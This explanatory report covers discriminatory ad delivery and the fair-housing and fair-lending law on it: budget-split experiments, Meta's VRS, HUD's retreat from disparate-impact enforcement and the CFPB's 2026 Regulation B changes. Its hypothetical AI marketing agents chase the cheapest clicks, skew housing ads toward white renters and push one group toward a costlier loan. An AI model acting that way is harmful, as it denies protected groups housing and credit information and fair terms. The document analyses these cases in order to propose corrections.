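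The researchers therefore alternated between two pairs of campaigns. In one pair, one campaign targeted women and the other targeted men and unknown users. In the second pair, one campaign targeted men and the other targeted women and unknown users. The campaigns took turns by day and hour so they didn't bid against each other. Half the budget went to the campaigns that included men and half to those that included women. The researchers ran the test for both clicks and conversions over six weeks in early 2025.

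| Men's share, among users labelled male or female | Original campaign | Campaigns for one sex only | Campaigns for one sex plus unknown users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, clicks as the goal | 56.3% | 49.9% | 53.2% |
| Impressions, clicks as the goal | 55.0% | 52.2% | 54.7% |
| Impressions, conversions as the goal | 48.6% | 52.6% | 49.4% |

The split made spending on the men-only and women-only campaigns almost exactly equal, but impressions remained skewed towards men because women cost more to reach. When conversions were the goal, the same split turned a slight skew towards women into a larger one towards men. Corpus and Koenecke conclude that an advertiser has to keep updating the budgets as prices change.

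Including unknown users weakened the correction. When clicks were the goal, men's share of impressions fell by only 0.3 percentage points, far less than the margin of error. At the scale of the original campaign, about 400 more women would see the ad, compared with over 4,000 under the split that excluded unknown users.

The cost per thousand impressions was lowest in the original campaigns and highest in the campaigns for one sex only, with the others in between. Corpus and Koenecke present their design as a middle ground, and the results support this more clearly for cost than for skew. The original campaigns ran from April to November 2024, so the time of year or a change in rival bids may account for part of any difference.

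Imana and colleagues found that a budget split cost less than VRS, while Corpus and Koenecke found that one cost more than an uncorrected campaign. These findings can both be right, in which case advertisers pay extra for equal delivery with either method, but less with a split than with VRS.

Google gives nonprofits free advertising on condition that they pay no more than $2 a click, according to Corpus and Koenecke. If women's clicks cost more than men's, this cap shuts out more women than men, however the nonprofit divides its budget.

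### Where platforms forbid the split

Our Cleveland lender could not copy either of these tests, because platforms bar American advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by demographic group. That rule stops a lender from excluding women, but it also stops the lender from reserving half its budget for them. Meta also promised the Justice Department that it would offer housing advertisers no targeting options related to protected traits. The state agency could target women because it was advertising a website for entrepreneurs.

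A lender would struggle to split its ad budget by race because it doesn't know the race of the people it wants to reach. The researchers could do this because they had lists of voters who had stated their race.

Meta could split the lender's ad budget among audiences for the lender. It already does this for advertisers who ask, and it already estimates users' race for its Variance Reduction System (VRS). Imana and colleagues argue that extending these tools would take little engineering. The lender would never have to see anyone's race or sex, but it would still have to consider how far the law lets a creditor divide its ad budget by race.

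### The corrections as limits on an agent

A lender's instructions could require its marketing agent to apply any of these corrections while it looks for the cheapest applications. Nobody has yet shown how well this works in a live campaign, but the arithmetic in the earlier examples gives some idea.

For an agent, removing protected traits means it may use any data except race, sex and a list of obvious stand-ins for them. The agent that chose between a credit card and a high-cost loan already met this condition. It had no data on race, but it still sent 60% of group B and 20% of group A to the loan.

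A correction like VRS becomes a condition on results:

> get the most applications, provided that variance in reach is at most 5% and total reach is no lower than it would be without this condition

The second half of the condition rules out levelling down. To apply it, the lender has to estimate what the agent would have achieved without the condition, perhaps by running a small unconstrained campaign alongside the main one. The lender also needs to know the make-up of the audience, so for race it could apply the condition only to people who had left a name and address.

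The same kind of condition can apply to offers. Suppose the lender tells the agent that the shares of A and B offered the loan may differ by at most 5 percentage points. The agent would then offer the loan to one in eight people in segment 1, which is 7.5% of B and 2.5% of A, and show everyone else the card. With 1,000 people in each group, its earnings would fall 7%, from $3,480 to $3,235.

But the result depends on how much the company earns from each loan. If each loan sale earned $240 instead of $150, the most profitable way to meet the condition would be to send 95% of B and 90% of A to the loan. The gap would be 5 points, as instructed, but far more people in both groups would get the worse product. To prevent this, the lender must also forbid the agent from closing the gap by moving people from the card to the loan.

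A budget split becomes a condition on spending:

> get the most applications within each group, using a fixed share of the budget for each

The agent then can't move money from an expensive group to a cheap one. Platform rules prevent the lender from using this condition for its ads, but they don't govern how its loan officers spend their time. In the earlier example, two neighbourhoods supplied equal numbers of similar leads, but a flawed score gave all 1,000 calls to the first. The lender could tell the agent to divide the calls in proportion to the leads, 500 to each. One call in ten leads to a loan in either neighbourhood, so the lender would still make 100 loans and the correction would cost it nothing. The correction would also produce data showing that the score is wrong.

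## What does fair-housing law require?

Whether a skewed ad campaign violates the Fair Housing Act (FHA) depends on which provision applies and, for some provisions, on why the skew arose. The Act does not mention algorithms or set a permitted level of skew.

Suppose a company with 40 empty apartments in Cleveland tells a marketing agent to fill them as cheaply as possible. Its ads could reach 10,000 Black renters and 10,000 white renters who are equally able to afford the rent. After a month, 1,500 of the Black renters and 4,000 of the white renters have seen an ad, so the audience is 73% white. Nobody at the company mentioned race, and the agent had no data on it.

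### Which rules reach an ad?

The main rules are in sections 3604 and 3605 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, *Discrimination in the sale or rental of housing and other prohibited practices*. HUD's regulations, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), give examples of what those sections forbid.

| Rule | What it forbids | Must a plaintiff prove intent? |
|---|---|---|
| 3604(a) | Refusing to sell or rent a home, or otherwise making it unavailable | No, an unjustified effect is enough |
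| 3604(c) | Ads for a sale or rental that indicate a preference | No, the test is how an ordinary reader would take the ad |
| 3605 | Discrimination in offering home loans or setting their terms | No, an unjustified effect is enough |
| 24 CFR 100.70 | Steering | HUD now says yes, but its own regulations say an effect can be enough |
| 24 CFR 100.75(c)(3) | Choosing media or locations that deny a group information about housing | No, under the regulations as they stand |

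A company can argue that it has refused nobody because anyone may apply for its apartments. A plaintiff would reply that section 3604(a) also forbids a company to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" a home, and that people can't apply for an apartment they have never heard of. HUD took the plaintiff's position when it charged Facebook in 2019, but the case ended without a ruling.

A plaintiff who could prove intent would have a simpler case. If the agent saw in Meta's reports that each inquiry from a woman cost $18 and each from a man cost $25, and then chose pictures to draw more women, it would be using sex to decide who hears about the apartments. That looks like disparate treatment, even though the motive was to save money.

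Section 3604 also covers what happens after someone replies. Under 3604(b), the company may not discriminate in the services that go with a rental, which could include whether a caller reaches a leasing officer or a chatbot. Under 3604(d), it may not tell people, because of their race, that nothing is available when something is.

**Discriminatory ads.** Section 3604(c) concerns an ad's content. HUD's *FHEO Guidance on Advertising through Digital Platforms* (2024, since withdrawn) says courts ask whether the ad would suggest a preference to an "ordinary reader", regardless of what the advertiser meant. If the agent's ads show only a kitchen and a price, they would suggest no preference, so sending them mostly to white people probably does not violate this provision.

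Pictures of people could change that. In *Ragin v. New York Times* (1991), a federal appeals court let Black home seekers sue over two decades of housing ads in which almost all the models were white. An agent that keeps whichever picture gets the cheapest clicks could also end up with ads that show almost only white people. But a newspaper reader could see the whole run of ads, while a person on Instagram may see one or two, so the pattern might be visible only in the company's account.

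The agent might also write different ads for different people. HUD's guidance gives the example of a rental ad that warns "no criminal records!" in mostly Black neighbourhoods but omits the warning in white neighbourhoods. HUD thought this could break the law by discouraging Black applicants. It had the same concern about a mortgage ad that tells men the interest rates but tells women only that "getting a mortgage is easy!" It said advertisers might arrive at such differences through A/B testing or machine learning.

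**Home loans.** Section 3605 applies to businesses that make, buy or broker home loans, or that sell, broker or appraise homes. It covers loans for buying, building, improving or repairing a home, and any loan secured by one. If our lender's mortgage ads reached mostly white people, a plaintiff would have to argue that the lender had discriminated in "making available" a loan. If its agent showed Black visitors a costlier mortgage than white visitors with the same finances, the plaintiff could argue that the lender had discriminated in the loan's "terms or conditions". The second claim is easier to make because the plaintiff doesn't have to argue that not showing someone an ad makes the loan unavailable to them.

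HUD's steering rule, 24 CFR 100.70, forbids restricting or discouraging people's choice of neighbourhood because of race or another protected trait. Suppose a company owns apartment buildings on both sides of Cleveland, and its marketing agent advertises the east-side apartments to Black renters and the west-side ones to white renters. Both groups see ads, but the campaign helps keep the city segregated.

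In 2026 HUD told estate agents in a "Dear Colleague" letter that unlawful steering requires intent. The law firm Cooley's summary, *HUD Clarifies Scope of Fair Housing Act's Steering Prohibition*, says HUD wanted to reassure agents that they may discuss crime and schools if they give every client the same information. On this reading, the Cleveland campaign would be lawful if the agent running it had only followed the cheapest clicks. The reading is hard to reconcile with HUD's own regulations, which still allow the listed violations to be proved by their effect. It would also do little to protect software like the models Samad and colleagues tested, which recommended different areas of Chicago when the prompt changed only the buyer's race.

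**Choosing where to advertise.** The closest match to the Cleveland campaign is HUD's rule against "selecting media or locations" that deny part of the market information about housing because of a protected trait. It would naturally apply to a landlord who advertised only in a newspaper with mostly white readers. An agent that moves its budget between platforms is selecting media, and one that draws circles on a map is selecting locations. Meta's auction picks people one at a time, so it is less clear that it does either. The rule covers only sales and rentals, so it would not apply to our lender's mortgage ads.

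### Disparate impact in three steps

The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the FHA in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Dallas nonprofit had objected that Texas was awarding too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Court held 5–4 that "otherwise make unavailable" refers to the consequences of an action as well as its motive, and it read section 3605 the same way.

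HUD's current regulation, 24 CFR 100.500, divides such a case into three steps:

1. The plaintiff proves that a specific policy or practice has a discriminatory effect, meaning that it harms a protected class disproportionately or perpetuates segregation.
2. The defendant proves that the policy is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest.
3. The plaintiff can still win by proving that another practice would serve that interest with a less discriminatory effect.

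In the Cleveland case, the reach figures (40% of eligible white renters and 15% of eligible Black ones) are only part of what the plaintiff must show at the first step. The Court required "robust causality" to protect defendants from liability for disparities they did not create, so a plaintiff who relies on statistics must connect them to something the defendant does.

At the second step, the company would say that it has a legitimate interest in finding tenants on a limited budget. It would also have to show that its method serves that interest. If the agent was optimizing for cheap clicks, the company would need evidence that those clicks lead to leases.

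### What is the policy when the software changes every day?

The agent may move money between ads and neighbourhoods every morning, so a plaintiff has to decide which "policy" to attack.

A challenge to an agent's budget for one day is probably too narrow. In its 2015 *Inclusive Communities* decision, the Court suggested that a developer's choice to build in one place instead of another may not count as a policy, because it is a one-time decision. One day's spending by an agent looks similar. A challenge to a company's use of AI in general is probably too broad. When *Inclusive Communities* went back to the trial court, the nonprofit lost in 2016 because it had challenged the state agency's discretion as a whole and had not isolated a specific practice. Employment law lets a plaintiff challenge a whole hiring process if its parts can't be separated, but the FHA has no such clause.

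The best policy for a plaintiff to challenge is the rule that stays the same while the spending changes, such as "each morning, move the budget to wherever an inquiry cost least yesterday". The company chose that goal, or accepted it as a default, and kept it all month. A plaintiff could describe the rule in one sentence, connect it to the skew and say what should replace it. This is an argument by analogy, since courts developed these tests for human decisions and written policies.

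The plaintiff would then have to show that the rule caused the skew. The company could blame rival bids or Meta's predictions. A comparison campaign helps separate these causes. Suppose the company runs the same ads with the same goal and budget, but without the agent's daily changes, and reaches an audience that is 58% white. Against a 50% baseline, the agent's rule accounts for about 15 of the 23 points of skew, and the platform and its market account for the other 8.

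Whether this would satisfy a judge may depend on the court. In *Inclusive Communities Project v. Lincoln Property* (2019), the same nonprofit sued Dallas-area landlords who refused tenants with housing vouchers, most of whom were Black. The federal appeals court for Texas threw out the disparate-impact claim because the nonprofit had not shown how the landlords' policy caused the disparity. A year earlier, in *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park*, the appeals court for Virginia had let Latino families challenge a trailer park's demand for immigration papers. At the first step, the families needed to show only that the demand fell much more heavily on Latinos.

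Under the Texas approach, the Cleveland company could argue that it did not make white renters cheaper to reach, but under the Virginia approach, the plaintiff could answer that the company adopted a rule that predictably reaches fewer Black renters. The Virginia approach suits ad delivery better because an optimizer nearly always acts on differences that already exist. If companies were liable only for differences they had created, almost no company would be liable for its optimizer's results.

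### Does a better campaign setting count as an alternative?

Suppose the agent told the platform to aim for link clicks. The company later tries two other settings, each with the same $6,000 budget:

| Goal given to the platform | White renters reached | Black renters reached | Rental applications | Cost per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link clicks | 4,000 | 1,500 | 60 | $100 |
| Completed applications | 3,000 | 2,500 | 75 | $80 |
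| Reach | 3,000 | 2,900 | 50 | $120 |

Aiming ads at completed applications should count as a less discriminatory alternative, since it fills apartments more cheaply and reaches a more balanced audience. The example is invented, but in Corpus and Koenecke's test on Google Search, the balance between men and women in the audience did depend on the ads' goal.

Aiming for reach is a harder case because each application costs 20% more than when aiming for clicks. The Supreme Court requires an available alternative that serves the defendant's legitimate needs, and under HUD's regulation the test is whether another practice "could" serve the interest. Neither standard specifies how much extra cost a defendant must accept. The company would argue that a more expensive campaign does not serve its interest in saving money. The plaintiff would argue that the interest is in filling apartments, which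 a $120 application does as well as a $100 one. The outcome can therefore depend on how the interest is defined.

The plaintiff also has to prove what effect the alternative would have had. Outsiders can't rerun the company's campaign, but an agent that tests dozens of settings leaves a record of the ones it rejected. A log showing that the agent tried a cheaper, more balanced setting and dropped it by mistake would be strong evidence. For race, the log would record each setting's cost but not the racial balance of its audience, which an expert would have to estimate.

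An alternative must be lawful too. Reserving half the budget for Black renters would balance the audience, but it would sort people by race, which invites a claim of disparate treatment. In the 2015 decision, the Court warned that racial targets and quotas could raise constitutional problems, and it preferred remedies that remove the offending practice by neutral means. Changing the goal, widening the area or limiting how often one person sees the ad fits that preference better than dividing the budget by race.

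### The charge against Facebook and *United States v. Meta*

HUD charged Facebook with housing discrimination on March 28, 2019, under Ben Carson, President Trump's first housing secretary. The charge was a formal accusation after an investigation, not a court's finding. HUD alleged that Facebook's tools let advertisers exclude men or women from a housing ad with a toggle button, or exclude neighbourhoods by drawing a red line around them on a map.

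HUD also objected to how Facebook delivered ads after advertisers had chosen their audience. It alleged that even if a landlord wanted a broad audience, the delivery system would not show the ad to a diverse one if it predicted that some groups would respond more than others. On this theory, the platform's optimization can break the law against the advertiser's wishes.

Facebook chose to have the charge heard in federal court, so the case passed to the Justice Department. Its complaint in *United States v. Meta* (2022) attacked three parts of the system:

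- **Trait targeting.** Meta let housing advertisers include or exclude people by protected traits or close stand-ins for them.
- **Lookalike audiences.** Meta's tools, including the Special Ad Audience that was supposed to fix the problem, considered protected traits when finding people who resembled an advertiser's list.
- **Delivery algorithms.** Meta's models relied partly on protected traits to predict which people in the targeted audience should get a housing ad.

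The Justice Department argued that Meta engaged in disparate treatment by deliberately classifying its users by protected traits and designing algorithms that relied on those classifications. It also argued that the algorithms had a disparate impact because they affected groups differently.

The treatment theory would make it unlawful to use a person's sex in a model that decides who sees a housing ad, even if the only aim was to predict clicks. If courts accepted this theory, a platform could avoid liability under it by deleting the field, as Facebook did with its lookalike tool, and the skew could remain almost unchanged. The impact theory doesn't depend on the model's inputs, so it is the one that matters for the Cleveland agent, which never had data on race.

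No court ruled on these allegations. The parties announced their settlement the day the Justice Department filed the complaint, and Meta built the Variance Reduction System under that agreement. The case shows what the government was willing to allege in 2022 and what terms Meta would accept to avoid a trial, but it sets no binding precedent.

### The federal retreat since 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and required agencies to review the regulations that impose it. An executive order directs federal agencies, but it can't amend a statute or overrule the Supreme Court.

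HUD changed its enforcement first. On September 16 and 17, 2025, it sent its fair-housing staff two memos that set new priorities and removed earlier guidance, according to the National Association of Realtors' *HUD Withdraws Fair Housing Guidance Documents* (2025). The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* reports that HUD now prioritizes claims of intentional discrimination over disparate-impact claims.

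HUD's *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026), published on April 6, lists the 2024 guidance on digital advertising among the documents withdrawn on September 17, 2025. In that guidance, HUD had warned that delivery systems could skew who sees a housing ad without the advertiser's direction or knowledge. It had also told platforms to check their targeting tools for differences in delivery and to offer housing advertisers the least discriminatory tools that met a legitimate need.

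When it withdrew the guidance, HUD said it would keep only guidance that was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance, and that some documents went beyond the statute. It did not explain what, if anything, was wrong with its advice on advertising. In July it withdrew 13 more documents, mostly on fair housing (Williams, 2026, *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents*).

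The guidance was never binding, so withdrawing it did not legalize any campaign that had been illegal. HUD says that violations of the Act's text remain subject to enforcement and that people may sue within two years, whatever HUD decides about their complaint. Advertisers did lose the agency's detailed account of how the Act applies to targeting and delivery.

### The plan to repeal the disparate-impact rule

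On January 14, 2026, HUD proposed to delete 24 CFR 100.500, which contains the three-step test. The proposal would also delete the sentence in 24 CFR 100.5(b) that lets a plaintiff use a practice's discriminatory effect to prove the kinds of discrimination the regulations describe. The rules on steering and on choosing advertising media would stay, but without HUD's statement that a practice can violate them through its effect alone.

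The proposal does not appear to have become final by early December 2026. In a supplemental notice on August 10, HUD also proposed removing similar rules for recipients of HUD funds under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. Comments on that addition closed on October 9, according to *HUD Proposes to Eliminate Agency's Title VI Disparate Impact Regulations* (Williams, 2026). HUD proposed no further change to the FHA part.

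HUD defends the repeal by saying that the rule presumes discrimination whenever outcomes differ between groups and no longer reflects current case law. It also thinks judges should interpret the Fair Housing Act themselves, because they no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute after the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

The complaint about a presumption does not fit the rule's text, which requires the plaintiff to prove that a practice caused the disparity and then lets the defendant justify the practice. The complaint about the rule's age is stronger, because HUD wrote the test in 2013, two years before the Supreme Court required robust causality. HUD tried to reflect the Court's decision in a 2020 revision, but a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked it before it took effect, and HUD restored the 2013 version in 2023.

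HUD made a broader argument in its August discussion of Title VI. It said that an organization can be liable for a disparity it would discover only by investigating, and that fear of this liability pushes organizations to count people by race and balance the numbers, which the Constitution may forbid. The Cleveland company's advertising illustrates the concern. The company can't see the race of its audience, so it would have to estimate people's race to check for skew, and the obvious correction would be to give the agent a racial target. But the company also has neutral options, such as aiming for completed applications.

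HUD can't simply apply its Title VI argument to housing. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court said that Title VI itself forbids only intentional discrimination, but in 2015 it concluded that the Fair Housing Act also forbids some unintentional discrimination.

Critics say the repeal would weaken the main tool against policies that look neutral but discriminate. Williams, of the National Low Income Housing Coalition, says disparate impact exposes discrimination that neutral policies can hide. She also objects that HUD gave the public 30 days to comment on the January proposal, though its own policy is 60. HUD defended the shorter period by citing the tens of thousands of comments it had received on earlier versions. In *Comments on HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups urged HUD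 to keep the rule. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* warns that repeal may narrow one of the few remaining ways for people at risk of losing their homes to challenge structural barriers.

The National Council of State Housing Agencies took a middle position, asking HUD to consider amending the rule to spell out what a plaintiff must show at the first step (NCSHA, 2026). In a case about a marketing agent that changes its behaviour daily, that would help both sides more than deleting the test.

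### What repeal would leave in place

Repealing HUD's rule would not remove disparate-impact liability, which comes from the statute as the Supreme Court reads it. Federal appeals courts had recognized such claims for decades before HUD had a rule. Under *Loper Bright*, judges also owe no more deference to a new HUD view that the Act excludes unintended effects than to its old view that the Act covers them. HUD says that its proposal "does not change any requirements or affect any rights or obligations".

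A renter who missed the Cleveland ads could therefore still bring a disparate-impact claim in federal court, if she had standing to sue, and perhaps another under state law. But she would be less likely to get HUD's help, which matters in advertising cases because she can't demand a platform's records before suing. HUD investigated Facebook before charging it in 2019, and few renters could do the same.

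Repeal would also arguably remove the uniform federal framework for judging discriminatory effects, according to Financial Services Perspectives, a law-firm blog. Courts would still have the Supreme Court's decision and their own precedents, but they could differ more over who must prove what. A company that advertises nationally might find the same campaign setting much easier to defend in Texas than in Virginia.

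Only Congress or the Supreme Court can end this liability altogether. The 2015 decision was 5–4, and three justices in the majority have since left the Court.

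## What does fair-lending law require?

Unlike the Fair Housing Act, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers credit cards, car loans and business loans as well as mortgages. However, it protects "applicants", and a person who never sees an ad for a loan rarely applies for it.

For half a century, a rule against discouraging people from applying for credit partly filled that gap. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) narrowed the rule in July 2026 and declared that ECOA does not cover unintended effects. Plaintiffs in two lawsuits are asking courts to undo the changes.

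### People who never apply

ECOA makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant, with respect to any aspect of a credit transaction". The Federal Reserve, which wrote the first rules under the Act, saw in 1975 that lenders could get around this by discouraging people from applying. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which contains the new rule and the reasons for it, gives the example of a sign offering credit only to people under 65. A 70-year-old who read the sign and walked away would not be an applicant, so the lender would arguably not have broken the law.

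The Federal Reserve therefore banned statements, "in advertising or otherwise", that would discourage a reasonable person from applying because of a protected trait. The ban became part of Regulation B, which implements ECOA and which the CFPB took over in 2011. In 1985 the Federal Reserve added official commentary that extended the ban to "acts or practices". Agencies later used it to challenge where lenders chose to open branches and advertise.

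People who never see an ad can't easily enforce this rule themselves because, according to the CFPB, only an "aggrieved applicant" may sue under ECOA. The nurse who never saw the mortgage ad would have to rely on a government agency to bring a case.

### The Townstone case

Townstone Financial, a small mortgage lender in Chicago, promoted itself through a radio show and podcast. The CFPB sued it in 2020, alleging that the hosts' remarks would discourage Black people from applying. In one episode, a host called weekends on the city's South Side "hoodlum weekend". The CFPB also noted that the company drew very few applications from Black neighbourhoods.

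In 2023 a federal judge dismissed the case against Townstone because ECOA refers only to applicants. The federal appeals court in Chicago reversed the dismissal in July 2024. It held that the regulation's ban on discouraging prospective applicants was consistent with ECOA, because Congress had authorized regulations to prevent "circumvention or evasion" of the Act. The court did not decide whether Townstone's remarks had violated the ban.

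Townstone settled that November and paid $105,000. In March 2025 the CFPB, under new leadership, joined Townstone in asking the trial judge to cancel the settlement and return the money. The CFPB now said it had pursued the company for its speech. The judge refused in June 2025, citing the need for final judgments to stay final.

The appeals court's decision supports the government's power to regulate marketing to people who haven't applied. But the case concerned remarks that people could hear, and the court did not decide whether a lender discourages people from applying by failing to show them an ad.

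### Regulation B before and after

The CFPB published its changes on April 22, 2026, and they took effect on July 21. It had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal without changing the substance.

| | Before July 21, 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended effects | A neutral practice could be unlawful if it hurt a protected group and a less harmful one would serve the business as well | A neutral practice is unlawful only if the lender designs or applies it as a proxy, with intent |
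| What can discourage | Statements, and also acts or practices | Only words and images |
| Test for discouragement | Would it discourage a reasonable person from applying? | Should the lender know that a reasonable person would expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected trait? |
| Ads aimed at one group | Agencies could argue that they discouraged everyone else | They cannot count as discouraging people they were not meant for |
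| Special credit programs run for profit | Could select people by race or sex | Cannot select by race, color, national origin or sex |

The changes to the discouragement rule apply only to conduct after they take effect. An agency could still challenge a campaign from June 2026 under the old wording, and ECOA generally allows five years to bring a case.

### Does ECOA cover unintended effects?

Regulation B had recognized an "effects test", its name for disparate impact, since 1977. The CFPB now says the test was based on a misreading of ECOA. In its view, Congress must signal that it means to cover effects, as it did in the Fair Housing Act with the words "otherwise make unavailable". ECOA has no such words. The Federal Reserve had instead based the test on congressional reports from 1975 and 1976, one of which said that courts could "look at the effects of a creditor's practices".

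Section 3605 of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, poses a difficulty for the CFPB. Like ECOA, it doesn't mention effects. It forbids discrimination "because of race", yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. Opponents of the new rule argue that ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of race", should allow them too.

The CFPB replies that the Court read section 3605 alongside other parts of the Fair Housing Act. One part exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, an exemption that would be pointless if the Act banned only intentional discrimination. According to the CFPB, ECOA's exemptions protect lenders that openly consider a trait such as age, so they make sense even if ECOA bans only intentional discrimination.

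Opponents also point out that ECOA requires courts setting punitive damages to consider how far a violation "was intentional", which seems to imply that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answers that the phrase may refer to degrees of intent, such as acting on purpose or merely knowingly.

Lower courts have mostly favoured the view that ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, though they have seldom examined the question closely. The federal appeals court for the western states accepted such claims in 1982, and two other appeals courts have assumed without deciding that the Act allows them. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. Judges will decide it without deferring to the CFPB, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), says it is unclear whether they will agree with the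 agency.

Like HUD, the CFPB argues that fear of liability pushes lenders to consider race. The Mortgage Bankers Association makes a similar claim in its challenge to a New Jersey rule, as Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. Opponents reply that the CFPB gave no examples of lenders doing this, and that approving one borrower doesn't require refusing another. The second point is stronger for loans than for ads, because a lender with a fixed ad budget often has to show an ad less to one group to show it more to another.

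Commenters also warned that intent is especially hard to prove when software makes the decisions. The CFPB replied that disparate-impact liability could burden AI developers and hold back models that might expand access to credit. It said the limit on liability was Congress's choice in any case.

### When can an ad discourage someone?

Under the new rule, a lender's decision about where to advertise is no longer a "statement", even if it sends a message. The CFPB reasons that people who never received an encouraging ad may not know it exists, so the ad can't have discouraged them from applying.

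That is true in the ordinary sense of "discourage", but it leaves out people like the nurse, who don't apply because they never hear about the loan. The CFPB acknowledges that lenders may exclude some groups from advertising campaigns and that some people may not learn about every available loan. It expects that lenders' freedom to aim encouraging ads at any group will partly make up for this.

State attorneys general and consumer groups objected that a lender could now hang a sign reading "We Love White People, Come Apply for a Mortgage!" The CFPB replied that such a sign would still be illegal because it would address the general public and express a preference for one race. This reasoning works less well for an online ad that only white people see, because the ad doesn't address the general public and the new commentary treats encouraging one group as harmless to everyone else.

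The CFPB says a message's intended recipients are the people the lender could reasonably expect to receive it. For a letter, these are the addressees, and for a radio broadcast, the general public. The CFPB doesn't say who the intended recipients are when a lender targets all of Cleveland and an algorithm shows the ad to a fifth of the city.

The new rule also lists statements lenders may make, including support for local police and advice to check a neighbourhood's crime statistics before buying a home. Several commenters noticed that these examples resemble the remarks in the Townstone case. The CFPB warns that context can still change what a statement means, but a similar case would be much harder to win today.

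### Special purpose credit programs

ECOA lets a for-profit lender run a special purpose credit program "to meet special social needs". For example, a bank might have offered business loans on easier terms to women who would probably not have qualified under its usual standards. The program needed a written plan that identified the group and explained how the bank would lend to it.

For-profit lenders can no longer select people for these programs by race, color, national origin or sex. They may still select by religion, marital status, age or income from public assistance, but only with evidence that, without the program, each borrower would be refused credit because of that trait.

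The CFPB reasons that ECOA already bars lenders from refusing people because of race or sex, so nobody should need a program based on those traits to get a loan. Critics answer that the programs were meant to address gaps that remain even when no lender openly discriminates, such as those left by decades of unequal access to mortgages. They also argue that few lenders will use the remaining option, because they would have to say that they would otherwise refuse people for an illegal reason.

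The only example in the new commentary is an energy conservation program for the elderly. Industry commenters pointed out that ECOA already lets lenders favour elderly applicants, so such a program may not need the exception.

The restrictions don't apply to programs that nonprofits run for their members or for economically disadvantaged people, or to programs that a law expressly authorizes. In June 2026 the CFPB also withdrew its earlier guidance on how for-profit lenders could set up special purpose credit programs, as Lee (2026) reports in *CFPB rescinds 2020 advisory opinion affecting SPCP offerings*.

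### Four campaigns under the new rule

The table applies the rule to four things a marketing agent might do. The answers differ for home loans, which the FHA also covers.

| What the agent does | Credit card | Home loan |
|---|---|---|
| Shows an ad mostly to men without using data on sex | Lawful under the new rule | Open to a disparate-impact claim under the FHA |
| Routes people by a racial proxy that nobody intended | Lawful under the new rule, but courts may disagree | Unlawful under the FHA if the effect is unjustified |
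| Keeps using the proxy after its operator learns of it | Unsettled, but unlawful if the operator wants the racial result | The same, and unlawful under the FHA if the effect is unjustified |
| Spends more on ads to an underserved group | Lawful by neutral means, unsettled if it selects people by race or sex | The same |

Suppose an agent advertises a credit card to everyone in Ohio, and 70% of the people who see the ad are men because men's clicks cost less. The company has not broken the new rule, because the women who didn't see the ad are not applicants, they received no statement that would make them expect a refusal, and nobody chose the audience by sex.

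The answer is less clear if the agent sees the cost figures for each sex and deliberately aims the ad at men. The new commentary protects an encouraging ad from a discouragement claim, but it doesn't say whether choosing the audience by sex is disparate treatment. An industry commenter asked when marketing based on protected traits becomes disparate treatment, and the CFPB declined to give guidance. An ad that told the general public the card was for men would be unlawful.

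In the card and loan example, the agent sorted visitors into segments that acted as a proxy for group, sending 60% of group B and 20% of group A to the costly loan. This is lawful under the new rule because nobody designed or applied the segments in order to treat the groups differently.

A borrower who took the costly loan is an applicant, so she could sue and ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA. Even if the court agreed, she might not win, because ECOA protects lenders that act in good faith "in conformity with" an official rule, including one that a court later strikes down. The company would argue that it had followed Regulation B. She could reply that failing to forbid a practice is different from approving it.

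Suppose a manager then gets a report showing the 60-to-20 split and keeps the agent running because the loan earns more. The new rule requires an "intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on a protected trait, and knowing about a result doesn't always mean intending it.

In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney*, a 1979 constitutional case, the Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference for veterans, nearly all of whom were men. It said that a discriminatory purpose means acting "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. If courts apply that test here, a manager who keeps the segments only for the profit has a defence, but one who keeps them because the company would rather sell its better card to group A does not.

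The report would still be useful evidence for a plaintiff, especially if the manager had rejected an alternative that earned just as much. A plaintiff could also quote the CFPB's explanation of punitive damages, which describes reckless disregard for the law as "a form of intentional behavior". But the quotation helps only if the manager disregarded a legal duty, and the dispute is about whether ECOA imposes one.

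This gives companies a reason not to look for proxies. Two firms that test lenders' models for bias, BLDS and SolasAI, joined the first lawsuit partly because they expect less demand for their services, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*.

Regulation B lets lenders keep the results of certain voluntary self-tests out of a lawsuit, provided they correct any likely violation the tests reveal. Tests that use invented customers may qualify, but a statistical analysis of existing loan files generally doesn't.

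If a marketing agent finds that few Black people see its ads and spends more to reach them, the extra spending is unlikely to be unlawful discouragement, because the new commentary allows encouraging messages aimed at one group. The CFPB also says that outreach to underserved people can advance ECOA's purpose.

It did, however, delete an older comment that expressly allowed lenders to seek out members of disadvantaged groups. It says the deletion changes nothing. Some lenders had asked it to keep the comment because they feared that considering race in their marketing could expose them to claims of disparate treatment.

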